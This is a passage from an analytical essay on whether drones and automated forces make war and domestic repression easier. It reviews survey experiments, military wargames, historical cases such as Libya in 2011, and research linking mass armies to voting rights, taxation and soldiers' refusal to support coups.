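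Participants supported drone strikes more than attacks by ground troops, whatever the aim of the attack. The difference was small, about the same size as the difference in support between men and women. Average support stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove". Walsh and Schulzke conclude that critics are right that drones increase support for attacks, but that this effect would rarely decide whether a country goes to war.

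They repeated the terrorism version for their book with two new samples, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and 1,202 adults from Mechanical Turk. Participants rated their support for the attack on a seven-point scale. In the representative sample, after adjusting for age, party and other traits, the odds of choosing the strongest support were 28% lower for people who read about ground troops than for people who read about drones. If half of the drone group had chosen the strongest support, about 42% of the ground troop group would have done so. Without the adjustment, the odds were 21% lower, and the result could more easily have been due to chance. In the Mechanical Turk sample, the adjusted odds were 35% to 37% lower, depending on which traits the analysis included.

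Respondents in both samples supported using crewed aircraft about as much as using drones. Walsh and Schulzke attribute this to decades of American air superiority, which have made all air war look safe to the public. If so, taking the pilot out of an aircraft wins a president little extra public support. Keeping soldiers off the ground wins more, and both crewed aircraft and drones can sometimes do that.

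Participants expected fewer American casualties with drones, but did not think drones were more likely to succeed or less likely to kill civilians. That suggests they preferred drones because drones protect soldiers. But the news story had told them as much, so they may only have been repeating what they had read.

A separate experiment in the book left this information out. Participants made five choices, each between two attack plans that differed in weapon, target, aim, chance of success, risk to civilians and international approval. They again preferred drones to ground troops and showed no clear preference between drones and crewed aircraft. A good chance of success or a high risk to civilians changed their choices more than the weapon did.

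Even this modest preference for drones may overstate the effect of the weapon itself. Participants who read that the president has chosen drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for soldiers, and so imagine a different war from the one other participants imagine. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) reports three experiments that addressed this problem by telling participants that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops. In those experiments, support for attacks with drones did not differ from support for attacks with ground troops.

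This is the cleaner test of whether people like drones for their own sake. It less clearly shows that a president would gain no political benefit from using them, because real presidents choose their weapons and voters may draw conclusions from the choice. If people support a drone strike partly because they assume the president had good reasons to avoid a ground attack, the president still benefits from their support.

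Evidence from other countries is thinner. In the RAND dissertation's survey of Russians, moral arguments influenced support for an intervention most, and robots made no significant difference. This does not prove that robots had no effect, and people in an authoritarian state may hide their doubts about a war. Still, the finding does not support the idea that robots would make an intervention popular in Russia.

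Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested public support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what they told participants about the risk that the weapon would misidentify its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

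The experiment measured approval of the weapon, not of the war. A voter might accept a war but want soldiers to fight it, or oppose the war whatever weapon is used. The experiment does suggest that the public would react to evidence that autonomous weapons hit the wrong people, and that this reaction would not be limited to Americans.

All these surveys measure people's first response to a hypothetical attack. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were popular at the start and lost support later. A leader who fights with machines may therefore gain little support at the start but lose less of it as the war goes on, and these surveys cannot detect that. The surveys also don't show how much public opinion influences leaders. More than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so George W. Bush did not need drones to make it popular, but a few percentage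 points of extra support might matter in a closely divided country.

### What military planners do when they lose a drone

A leader may care about casualties more than voters do, or may overestimate how much voters care. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied how American presidents' attitudes to risk affect their use of uncrewed weapons. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites their 2017 article, among others, for the finding that presidents, security officials and the public are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. This preference shows that drones can replace crewed missions, but it only suggests that they add new ones, because a president who chose a drone might have sent a pilot if no drone had been available.

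Lin-Greenberg focused on what happens once a drone is in the air. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander. In every game, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was an MC-12 whose crew of four died.

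All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven games are very few, but the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance of random assignment giving those three the crewed aircraft was only 1 in 35.

The players' discussions help explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they did not want to ignore the attack, because they feared Katunia would then shoot at something more valuable. One team proposed sending fighter jets with future drones and threatening to strike if Katunia attacked again. Others suggested diplomatic protests or a show of force near the border.

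The teams that had lost a crew were angrier and accepted more risk. Two of them sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, they tried to limit the violence. One team debated whether to destroy the enemy's command posts, a company of missile launchers or nothing, and settled on a single launcher. An officer argued for moving forces into position first and striking only if Katunia persisted, but lost the argument.

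In these games, the loss of a crewed aircraft always meant four deaths, so the teams might have been responding only to the deaths. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a survey of 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose a response on a five-step scale from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. In the versions with a crewed aircraft, the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Putting a person in danger seems to provoke retaliation whether or not that person dies.

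The players advised a military commander, while a president would also face voters, allies and the press. All the teams were American, the enemy made no moves of its own, and the drone was an ageing model that several players considered disposable. Lin-Greenberg expects less restraint if an enemy keeps shooting down drones, especially if the fleet is small. The games therefore support only the narrow conclusion that losing one unarmed drone creates much less pressure to strike back than losing a crew.

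### More missions, milder responses

Drones can make governments both more willing to use force and less likely to escalate, because the two effects apply to different decisions. A government will send a drone on some missions for which it would not risk a crew. If the enemy shoots the drone down, the government has lost less than it would have with a crewed aircraft, so it has less reason to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, defends both claims with surveys, wargames and the history of American and Israeli drones. He expects drones to cause more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk about his later work.

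Whether the world becomes safer depends on how large the effects are. The number of retaliatory strikes in a year is the number of flights, times the chance that a rival shoots at each one, times the chance that the owner then strikes back. The figures below are invented.

| Aircraft | Flights a year | Chance that a rival shoots one down | Chance that the owner strikes back | Expected strikes a year |
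|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 100 | 1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Drones, same number of flights | 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Drones, three times as many flights | 300 | 1% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Drones, more flights and bolder rivals | 300 | 3% | 10% | 0.9 |

With the same number of flights, restraint cuts the expected strikes by four-fifths. Extra flights offset part of this reduction, and bolder rivals can more than offset it. The last row is plausible because a rival who expects no retaliation has less reason to hold fire. Lin-Greenberg tested this in another wargame and found that players were more likely to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft.

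Russia's two losses to Turkey in 2015 are the closest thing to a natural experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with air defence systems to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions on Turkey. The comparison supports Lin-Greenberg's theory, but Russia could also disown a drone more easily than a dead pilot, and the second shootdown may have looked like the start of a pattern.

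Other incidents can be interpreted in more than one way. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Donald Trump ordered airstrikes, called them off less than an hour before they were due, and approved a cyberattack instead. He said, "We had nobody in the drone," and explained that a crew would have made a big difference. Lin-Greenberg treats this as restraint. An article in The Forge, an Australian military education journal, treats it as escalation, since Iran probably would not have attacked a crewed aircraft and the United States did respond. Both interpretations are reasonable. Together they suggest that Iran might not have shot down a crewed aircraft, but that the confrontation would probably have become more violent if it had.

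The Forge article's strongest example is from February 2018, when Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the situation. The article argues that Iran would not have taken such a risk with a crewed aircraft. The case also shows a limit to Lin-Greenberg's theory, because Israel had lost nothing when it bombed the base. The country whose airspace a drone enters may retaliate, however restrained the drone's owner is.

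### American drone strikes and the war in Libya

Under George W. Bush, the United States began to use drones to kill suspected militants in countries where it was not officially at war, such as Pakistan and Yemen. In early 2008 his administration increased the pace of strikes and relaxed the rules, so that operators no longer had to identify a target as a militant and could also attack people who behaved like militants, such as armed men travelling in a convoy. Barack Obama had promised to bring American troops home from Iraq, but he greatly expanded drone strikes in his first term. Congress offered little criticism of either president, according to *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*.

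Critics of robotic weapons would predict this. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky to the country that uses them. But nobody knows how many of the strikes would have happened without drones. In Yemen, the United States also used special forces, cruise missiles and crewed aircraft. After the attacks of September 2001, it had a strong motive to pursue Al-Qaeda by whatever means it had. Walsh and Schulzke also found that Americans supported attacks on terrorists more than attacks for other purposes.

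The campaigns also stayed limited, and none led to a large American ground war in Pakistan, Yemen or Somalia. Drones may have satisfied a demand for action that might otherwise have led to an invasion. Or these may have been places where no president would have fought at all if it had required thousands of troops. It is unclear from the record which explanation is right.

The American intervention in Libya in 2011 is more useful, because the administration had to explain why low risk to its own forces mattered legally. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" within 60 days of reporting them unless Congress authorises the operation. Obama reported the Libyan operation on 21 March, so the period ended on 20 May. NATO had taken over command by then, and most American aircraft were refuelling allied jets or gathering intelligence.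 But crewed American aircraft still attacked Libyan air defences, and Predator drones fired missiles at Muammar Gaddafi's forces.

In June the administration told Congress that none of this amounted to "hostilities" under the law. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this was because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate and the military means were modest. No Americans had died, no American ground troops were involved, and Libyan forces could hardly shoot back. Senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon had reportedly disagreed. The House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation but on the same day rejected a bill to restrict its funding, and the campaign continued until Gaddafi's death in October.

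Drones were only part of this argument, since crewed aircraft also took part at very low risk. Koh insisted that all four conditions mattered together, so he did not claim that a president could bomb any country without limit as long as no Americans were in danger. But the case shows how reducing the risk to soldiers can give a leader more freedom even if public opinion stays the same. The law was supposed to make Congress share responsibility for a war. If the meaning of "hostilities" depends partly on danger to American troops, a president who removes the troops can weaken that requirement, no matter how many people the attack kills on the other side.

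### Countries that buy drones, and the war in Ukraine

A more general test would compare how often countries with and without armed drones fight. But governments that expect to fight have the most reason to buy weapons, so more frequent fighting among drone owners would not prove that drones encourage war.

Countries with armed drones could go to war more than three times as often as other countries even if the drones had no effect. Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 have a dangerous rival or an insurgency, and 15 of them buy armed drones. Half of these 20 threatened countries go to war in the following decade, whether they have drones or not. Of the other 80 countries, five buy drones and one in ten goes to war, again regardless of drones. We would then expect eight of the 20 drone owners to go to war, or 40%, compared with 10 of the 80 countries without drones, or 12.5%.

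Comparing each country before and after it bought drones helps only a little, because a government may buy them when it starts to expect a war. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones effectively in 2020, when it fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh for 44 days. It had wanted the territory back since the 1990s. The drones may have persuaded its leaders that they could finally win, or the leaders may have bought them because they had already decided to fight. A good study would need countries that acquired drones for reasons unrelated to any expected war, but such cases are rare. In the 2020 survey experiments, the weather served this purpose by separating the weapon from the reasons for choosing it.

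Drones have been used far more heavily in Ukraine than in any other war, yet the Russian and Ukrainian armies have each probably had hundreds of thousands of soldiers killed or wounded. Drones have made soldiers near the front easier to find and kill, and both armies still need people there to hold ground. An army can therefore use millions of machines and still lose soldiers at a rate similar to those of twentieth-century wars.

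The war in Ukraine is weak evidence on whether drones cause wars to start, because Russia invaded in February 2022 with a conventional army of soldiers, tanks and artillery, before either side used small drones on a large scale. It is somewhat better evidence on how leaders respond to casualties. Vladimir Putin has kept fighting despite enormous losses, so casualties seem to restrain him much less than they would restrain most elected presidents. If so, replacing his soldiers with robots would remove a restraint that was already weak, though it might still spare him from having to find recruits.

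### From remotely piloted drones to autonomous weapons

The small public preference for attacks without ground troops probably applies best to robots, because it comes from the safety of the country's own forces. Walsh and Schulzke argue that autonomy would add nothing to this safety, since a drone pilot is already far from the battlefield. If they are right, voters would hardly care whether a pilot or a program flew the aircraft, though reports of mistaken killings might turn them against the program. Replacing infantry would matter more than replacing pilots, because the public in the American surveys made little distinction between drones and crewed aircraft but objected somewhat to sending troops. Robots that could hold ground would remove that objection, though the weather experiments are a reason not to expect a large change.

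The legal argument over Libya applies almost as well to ground robots. Koh relied on the limited danger to American forces and the limited scale of the operation, and neither point depends on using human pilots. A government that had ground robots could make the same argument about operations that would have needed troops in 2011. It is harder to predict how well the argument would work, because it was one administration's position, that administration's own lawyers disagreed about it, and a robot invasion would be hard to describe as a modest use of force.

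Autonomous weapons should also make first use easier, but only if commanders trust them. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) distinguishes autonomous munitions, which a person launches at a chosen kind of target, from vehicles that search for targets themselves and systems that would plan whole operations. Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects an enemy radar and then destroys it, is an autonomous munition. A leader could use it much as leaders use drones now. Horowitz expects armed forces to be wary of machines whose behaviour they cannot predict, and this would restrain the use of autonomous vehicles more than munitions. Even leaders who are not worried about losing soldiers may hesitate because the machine could attack the wrong target.

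Restraint after a loss carries over less reliably to autonomous weapons. Nobody dies when an enemy destroys an uncrewed machine, whether or not it was autonomous, so Lin-Greenberg's finding should hold for a simple shootdown. But his players knew that Katunia had attacked on purpose. If an autonomous weapon fires without an order, the victim has to decide whether the attack was an error, and may not believe the owner's explanation.

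In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The article in The Forge blames the ship's automated Aegis combat system, but the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked correctly and that the crew had misread its data. The case is therefore poor evidence of machine error, but better evidence that a victim may refuse to believe an attack was an accident. Iran's leaders treated this one as deliberate, and it would presumably be no easier to convince them that software had been at fault.

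Speed is another difference. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to debate. On one of the drone teams, a player asked whether to escalate to deter Katunia, and an officer replied that they did not want to start a war. Weapons that respond to an attack within seconds would leave no time for such an exchange, so their owner would have to settle the question in advance.

The drone campaigns and the war in Ukraine are the least applicable evidence because neither resembles a war between two automated forces, in which each side could lose a battle without losing many people. American drones mostly attacked people who could not shoot them down, and both armies in Ukraine still depend on soldiers.

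## What happened to war and politics when states needed more soldiers, or fewer?

No state has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines. But the number of soldiers states need has risen and fallen over the past four centuries, and those changes are the closest available test of what happens when rulers depend less on soldiers.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that a state uses for war. He argued that a high ratio tends to reduce inequality because rulers who need many fighters have to keep them loyal, whereas a small group of fighters can live off everyone else.

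### How railways made mass armies possible

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured something very similar, soldiers divided by population, for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below cover only years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
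| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.76 million | 3.4% |

Until 1900, armies grew roughly in line with populations. Mass armies, which draw on a large share of the population and usually rely on conscription, existed mainly in the first half of the 20th century.

Onorato and his co-authors attribute the rise of mass armies to railways. Earlier armies had to live largely off the land they crossed, and Napoleon's moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could carry food and ammunition to millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. France was the first to make major military use of railways, in its Italian campaign of 1859. After that year, the great powers' wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise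 missiles were becoming practical weapons, that share fell by 2 percentage points. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the "nation in arms", made no clear difference to either measure.

The evidence that railways helped create mass armies is stronger than the evidence that missiles contributed to their decline. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. This figure would be misleading if governments built more track because they expected war, but they seem mostly to have taken control of existing lines. The researchers have no similar evidence to support the link with missiles, and nuclear weapons fit the data about as well. Excluding the two world wars also changes the results considerably.

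Universal conscription mostly came after the railways. Several states had conscripted soldiers since the 17th century, but people with money could usually avoid service or pay someone to take their place. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1868 in Austria, 1874 in Russia, 1905 in France and 1916 in Britain. By the First World War, governments needed people from every class to fight, including many who could not vote.

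### The vote as payment for fighting

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, model a rich elite that can conscript poorer citizens but will lose its wars unless they fight hard. The elite can promise them benefits, paid for by taxes on itself, but it will be tempted to stop paying once peace returns. It can instead promise them the vote, which would let the poor majority set the taxes. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. If the elite breaks its promise, soldiers make no effort in the next war, and the victor permanently takes a share of everyone's income.

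The following numbers are invented. The elite earns 100 in each period, and soldiers will fight hard only for concessions that cost it 20. Income counts for 10% less with each period of delay. The probability of war is 50% in the period just after another war, and 5% in each period once peace has lasted. An elite that keeps its promise has 80 per period forever, which is worth 800 today. The table shows what breaking the promise would be worth.

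| Income lost after a defeat | Value of breaking the promise just after a war | Value of breaking it in lasting peace | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 947 | 972 | Concedes nothing |
| 50% | 735 | 860 | Grants the vote |
| 80% | 575 | 777 | Pays benefits and keeps power |

If defeat would cost the elite 10%, it would rather lose than make concessions. If defeat would cost 50%, the elite would pay soldiers the benefits it promised just after a war, when another seems likely, but would stop once peace had lasted. Soldiers can foresee this, so they will fight only for the vote, which the elite has to grant while it is still afraid. If defeat would cost 80%, the elite would keep paying even in lasting peace, so soldiers can trust its promise of benefits and it does not need to share power.

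Ticchi and Vindigni use the last case to explain Prussia, which had few natural borders. After Napoleon defeated its army in 1806, Prussia abolished serfdom and introduced conscription. Under Otto von Bismarck, Germany added health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, but its elite kept real power until 1918. They use Britain, which was safer on its island, as an example of the middle case. In 1918, Parliament extended the vote to all men and many women, raising the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. The theory fits both countries, but nobody measured in advance how much each elite stood to lose, so it would be easy to classify a country after seeing what its rulers did.

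People also won the vote in other ways. Britain extended it in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a mass war, and Ticchi and Vindigni accept that the main reasons were fear of revolution and rivalry within the elite. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands adopted universal suffrage between 1915 and 1919, although they stayed out of the First World War. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and India became a republic in 1950 with votes for all adults and no conscription. Even in Germany, where the Kaiser promised equal voting rights in 1917 to keep people fighting, democracy came only after defeat and revolution.

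If machines could win wars by themselves, the elite in the model would have no military reason to concede anything. That is a reason to worry for people who do not yet have political rights. It does not show that people who already have the vote would lose it, because the model assumes that the vote cannot be taken away.

In the United States, military service helped Black men win the vote but did not protect it once the government needed fewer soldiers. After the Civil War, supporters of votes for Black men pointed to their service in the Union army, and General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". The Fifteenth Amendment gave them the vote, but Southern states later took it from most of them in practice through measures such as poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries. The Supreme Court banned those primaries in 1944, during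 another mass war.

### Taxing the rich when the poor have to fight

The link between mass armies and taxes is easier to measure. Before 1914, top income tax rates never exceeded 10%, according to Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War adopted top rates above 70% during or soon after it.

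In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) compared 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. Mobilising for a mass war raised the top income tax rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points, while extending the vote to all men did not raise it. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, they found a similar pattern for inheritance taxes.

They argue that people support taxing the rich when the state has treated the rich too well in some other way. A government that conscripts a poor man's son while a rich man profits from the war invites demands that it "conscript" wealth too. Canada announced conscription in May 1917 and introduced an income tax bill in July, although its finance minister had rejected the idea as late as April. In Britain, taxes on an income of £100 rose from 5.4% in 1913 to 9.9% in 1918, while taxes on £10,000 rose from 8% to 42.5%.

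Governments may have taxed the rich because they needed the money, rather than for reasons of fairness. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) tries to separate these explanations by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same war debt. He mapped the home addresses of more than 839,000 British soldiers who died in the First World War. For each additional percentage point in the death rate among a constituency's conscripts, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections from 1918 to 1935. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for taxes that fell mainly on the rich, especially if they were Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too.

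His findings suggest that soldiers' deaths affected politics long after the fighting ended, which the loss of machines would not do. But the effect need not help the left or democracy. He cites research finding that places in Germany with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right.

Mass armies also seem to have led to higher taxes mainly where ordinary people already had some power. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's estimates, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point elsewhere. A second method gave a much smaller difference that could have been due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries in *War, inequality, and taxation* and concluded that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

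After the world wars, it became harder to argue that the rich should pay higher taxes because the poor had fought. According to Scheve and Stasavage, left-wing parties then had to rely on the weaker argument that the rich could afford to pay more. High top tax rates eventually fell, but people kept the vote. So if robots replaced soldiers, concessions that depend on a sense of shared sacrifice would probably be at greater risk than those that people can defend at elections.

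### Kant's cautious citizens

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant made the classic argument that citizens will hesitate to start a war if it requires their consent, because they would have to fight, pay for it, repair the damage and bear the debt afterwards. He thought a ruler who treats the state as his property can start a war for trivial reasons, since he will not have to give up his banquets or hunting trips.

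Kant's argument depends on voters and soldiers being largely the same people, or at least caring about each other. He did not think everyone should vote, and in other writings he excluded women and servants. He also wanted states to abolish standing armies over time, arguing that hiring men to kill and die treats them as machines in the hands of the state. He approved of citizens who trained voluntarily to defend their country. An automated force would avoid his objection to using people as machines, but it would also replace the soldiers who had a reason to oppose a war.

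Several studies support the self-interest part of his argument. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky (2011) told some Americans that a hypothetical war would involve conscription and others that volunteers would fight it. Conscription lowered support for the war, apparently because people feared it would affect them.

The American draft lottery of December 1969 assigned numbers to birthdays at random, and men with low numbers were more likely to have to fight in Vietnam. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker's *Caught in the Draft* (2011) found that men with low numbers became more opposed to the war and more liberal, and that some of these differences lasted for decades.

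There is evidence that politicians also respond when their own families are at risk. In *No Kin in the Game*, Eoin McGuirk, Nathaniel Hilger and Nicholas Miller compared members of Congress with draft-age sons to members with daughters of the same age. Those with sons were less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once their sons were too old to serve. However, a member could oppose conscription and still support a war.

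Together, these studies suggest that ending conscription removes a source of opposition to war. Robots would reduce opposition less in a country that already relies on volunteers, as the United States has since 1973, because most of its voters already don't expect to fight.

### When voters pay little for the army

Jonathan Caverley reverses Kant's argument in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). If a democracy fights mainly with expensive weapons, the average voter risks little, and richer people pay most of the taxes that buy the weapons. Caverley argues that such voters will rationally support a larger military and more wars, including wars with small stakes, without leaders having to deceive them.

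A hypothetical country has 100 households. Ninety earn 1 unit each and ten earn 11 each, for a total of 200. All pay the same tax rate and would benefit equally from a war. If the war requires labour from all households equally, an ordinary household receives 1% of the benefits and bears 1% of the costs, so it should support the war only if the total benefits exceed the total costs. If the war requires only machines, which are funded by taxes, the household still receives 1% of the benefits but pays 0.5% of the costs, because it earns 0.5% of the total income. It should then support any war whose benefits exceed half its costs. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, the household now has a political bias of 2.

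Higher tax rates for the rich would increase this bias. The taxes that mass armies helped create could therefore make wars fought by machines more attractive to ordinary voters. The effect would be weaker if the government paid for the machines by cutting pensions or health care, or if voters expected the enemy to attack their cities.

Caverley uses his theory to explain why the United States relied so heavily on bombs and artillery in Vietnam, even though fighting guerrillas required more soldiers on patrol. But the war also depended on conscripts and became very unpopular, so it is better evidence that voters might prefer firepower to soldiers than that they would choose a cheap war. The drone surveys are modest evidence for the theory, since the type of weapon changed Americans' support for an attack only slightly.

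### Contractors and foreign recruits

States have long made war easier to sustain at home by using soldiers whose deaths matter less to voters. According to Onorato and colleagues, about half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers in its long war against Spain were foreigners. Foreigners also made up over four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several key battles late in the Thirty Years War. Foreign recruits let small, well-financed states field armies as large as those of much bigger countries. France created its Foreign Legion in 1831 to fight outside mainland France, and the Legion did much of the fighting in France's colonial wars.

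The United States relied heavily on private contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly for supply, maintenance and guarding. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that about 8,000 contractors died in America's wars after September 2001, compared with about 7,000 members of the American military. Many of the contractors were not American, and the government published far less about them than about its troops.

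In *Private Security and Democracy* (2010), Deborah Avant and Lee Sigelman found that Americans reacted to contractors' deaths much as they did to soldiers' deaths when they learned of them. But newspapers covered contractors much less than soldiers. Using contractors therefore seems to help leaders mainly by making deaths less visible. With robots, there would be no deaths on the leaders' own side for journalists to uncover.

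None of this shows that contractors or foreign recruits caused additional wars, because a government may hire them after it has already decided to fight and cannot find enough citizens. But they can make a war easier to continue. Russia's Wagner company recruited tens of thousands of prisoners for the war in Ukraine, many of whom died at Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023, while the government avoided another unpopular mobilisation.

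### Mass armies did not keep the peace

Dependence on soldiers did not reliably restrain rulers, since the age of mass armies included the two deadliest wars in history. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and imperial Japan all conscripted millions of people without giving them a real choice about who governed. Dictators could make people fight through propaganda, punishment and fear of the enemy, without having to offer them power. Railways and conscription also let governments replace their losses for years. A ruler who needs many soldiers but can force them to serve may therefore be more dangerous than one who needs fewer but has to persuade them.

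Comparisons of many countries do not settle whether conscription makes war less likely. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James (2003), in *No Professional Soldiers, No Militarized Interstate Disputes?*, found that countries with conscript armies were more likely to get into military disputes. Jeffrey Pickering (2011), in *Dangerous Drafts?*, found that they also used force abroad more often between 1946 and 2001. But Joseph Vasquez (2005), in *Shouldering the Soldiering*, found that democracies with conscripts suffered fewer casualties in their disputes than democracies with volunteers, which suggests that democracies took more care with conscripts' lives.

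These findings may be compatible. Countries with dangerous neighbours have more reason both to conscript people and to fight, just as countries that expect a war have more reason to buy drones. Conscription also gives a government a large army that is already trained and poorly paid. Conscription may therefore make it easier for a leader to act before voters object, even while it makes voters more cautious. The experiments measure only the effect on voters.

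An automated force could be large and ready to use, like a conscript army, while putting few voters' families at risk, like an army of volunteers or foreigners. The historical studies cannot show what happens under this combination, because until now an army that large has had to recruit many people.

### What soldiers can do that robots cannot

Volunteer soldiers keep much of the influence that conscripts have. They and their families can vote, their communities mourn them when they die, and people who dislike a war can refuse to enlist. In 2005, during the war in Iraq, the US Army missed its annual recruiting target by more than 6,000 people.

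A mercenary usually cannot vote in the country that pays him, and few people there may mourn him if he dies. But he can quit, demand more money or turn on his employer. In June 2023, fighters from the mercenary company Wagner seized the Russian city of Rostov-on-Don and marched towards Moscow before their leader called off the mutiny. Hiring Wagner had made the Kremlin somewhat less dependent on Russian families, but it had also made the Kremlin dependent on an armed company.

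A robot cannot vote, ask for higher pay or leave grieving parents. It might malfunction or follow someone else's orders, but it has no interests to bargain for. A state with an automated force would still depend on the citizens who build, program and repair its robots, and they could bargain for their own interests. They would probably be fewer, better paid and much less representative of the country than conscripts.

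The United States still has about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than half a percent of its population. The political damage from deaths should fall fairly steadily as robots replace people in combat. The power to refuse orders may not decline as steadily, because a few thousand technicians or pilots could still stop a force from operating if nobody could replace them. That power could last through most of the shift to robots and then disappear quickly near the end.

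## Could a ruler turn an automated force against their own country?

A ruler who wants to break the law by force needs people to do it. In a coup, a small group illegally seizes state power. In an executive coup, the group's leader already heads the government and may shut the legislature, ignore the courts or cancel an election. In a crackdown, a government uses force against its own citizens to stay in power. Soldiers and police can stop any of these by refusing to take part. An automated force would need far fewer soldiers and police, so it matters how often their refusal has changed the outcome.

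### How a minority of soldiers can take over a country

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Successful plotters have often controlled only a small part of the army. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this is possible because most officers want above all to avoid fighting their fellow soldiers and to end up on the winning side. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and the plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

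Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer would lose 10 units by backing the losing side in a coup and nothing by backing the winner. The officer also dislikes the plotters, and would lose another 2 by backing them. If q is the probability that the coup succeeds, the officer's average loss is 10(1 − q) + 2 from backing it and 10q from opposing it, so the officer will back it if q is above 0.6. If every officer is in the same position, they will all resist when each expects the others to resist, but when each expects the others to give in, they will all back a coup that none of them wanted.

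Plotters seize radio and television stations because a broadcast reaches every officer at once, and each officer knows the others have heard it too. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies advanced AI, describes another of Singh's examples in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that objecting would be dangerous.

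In Ghana on 4 June 1979, junior soldiers freed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, who was on trial for an earlier mutiny, and took him to the state radio station. He announced that the ranks had taken over. The army's commander organised a counterattack and made his own broadcast, but the rebels killed him and the government fell. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly every armed person in the country. But the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, officers began to doubt that the coup would succeed, and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days.

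### When troops refuse to fire

Ordinary people can also change what soldiers expect. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, which includes disobeying orders as well as changing sides. Large peaceful crowds encourage defection because they are likely to include people the soldiers know. Chenoweth describes a policeman in Belgrade who ignored an order to shoot at protesters in 2000 because he knew his children were among them.

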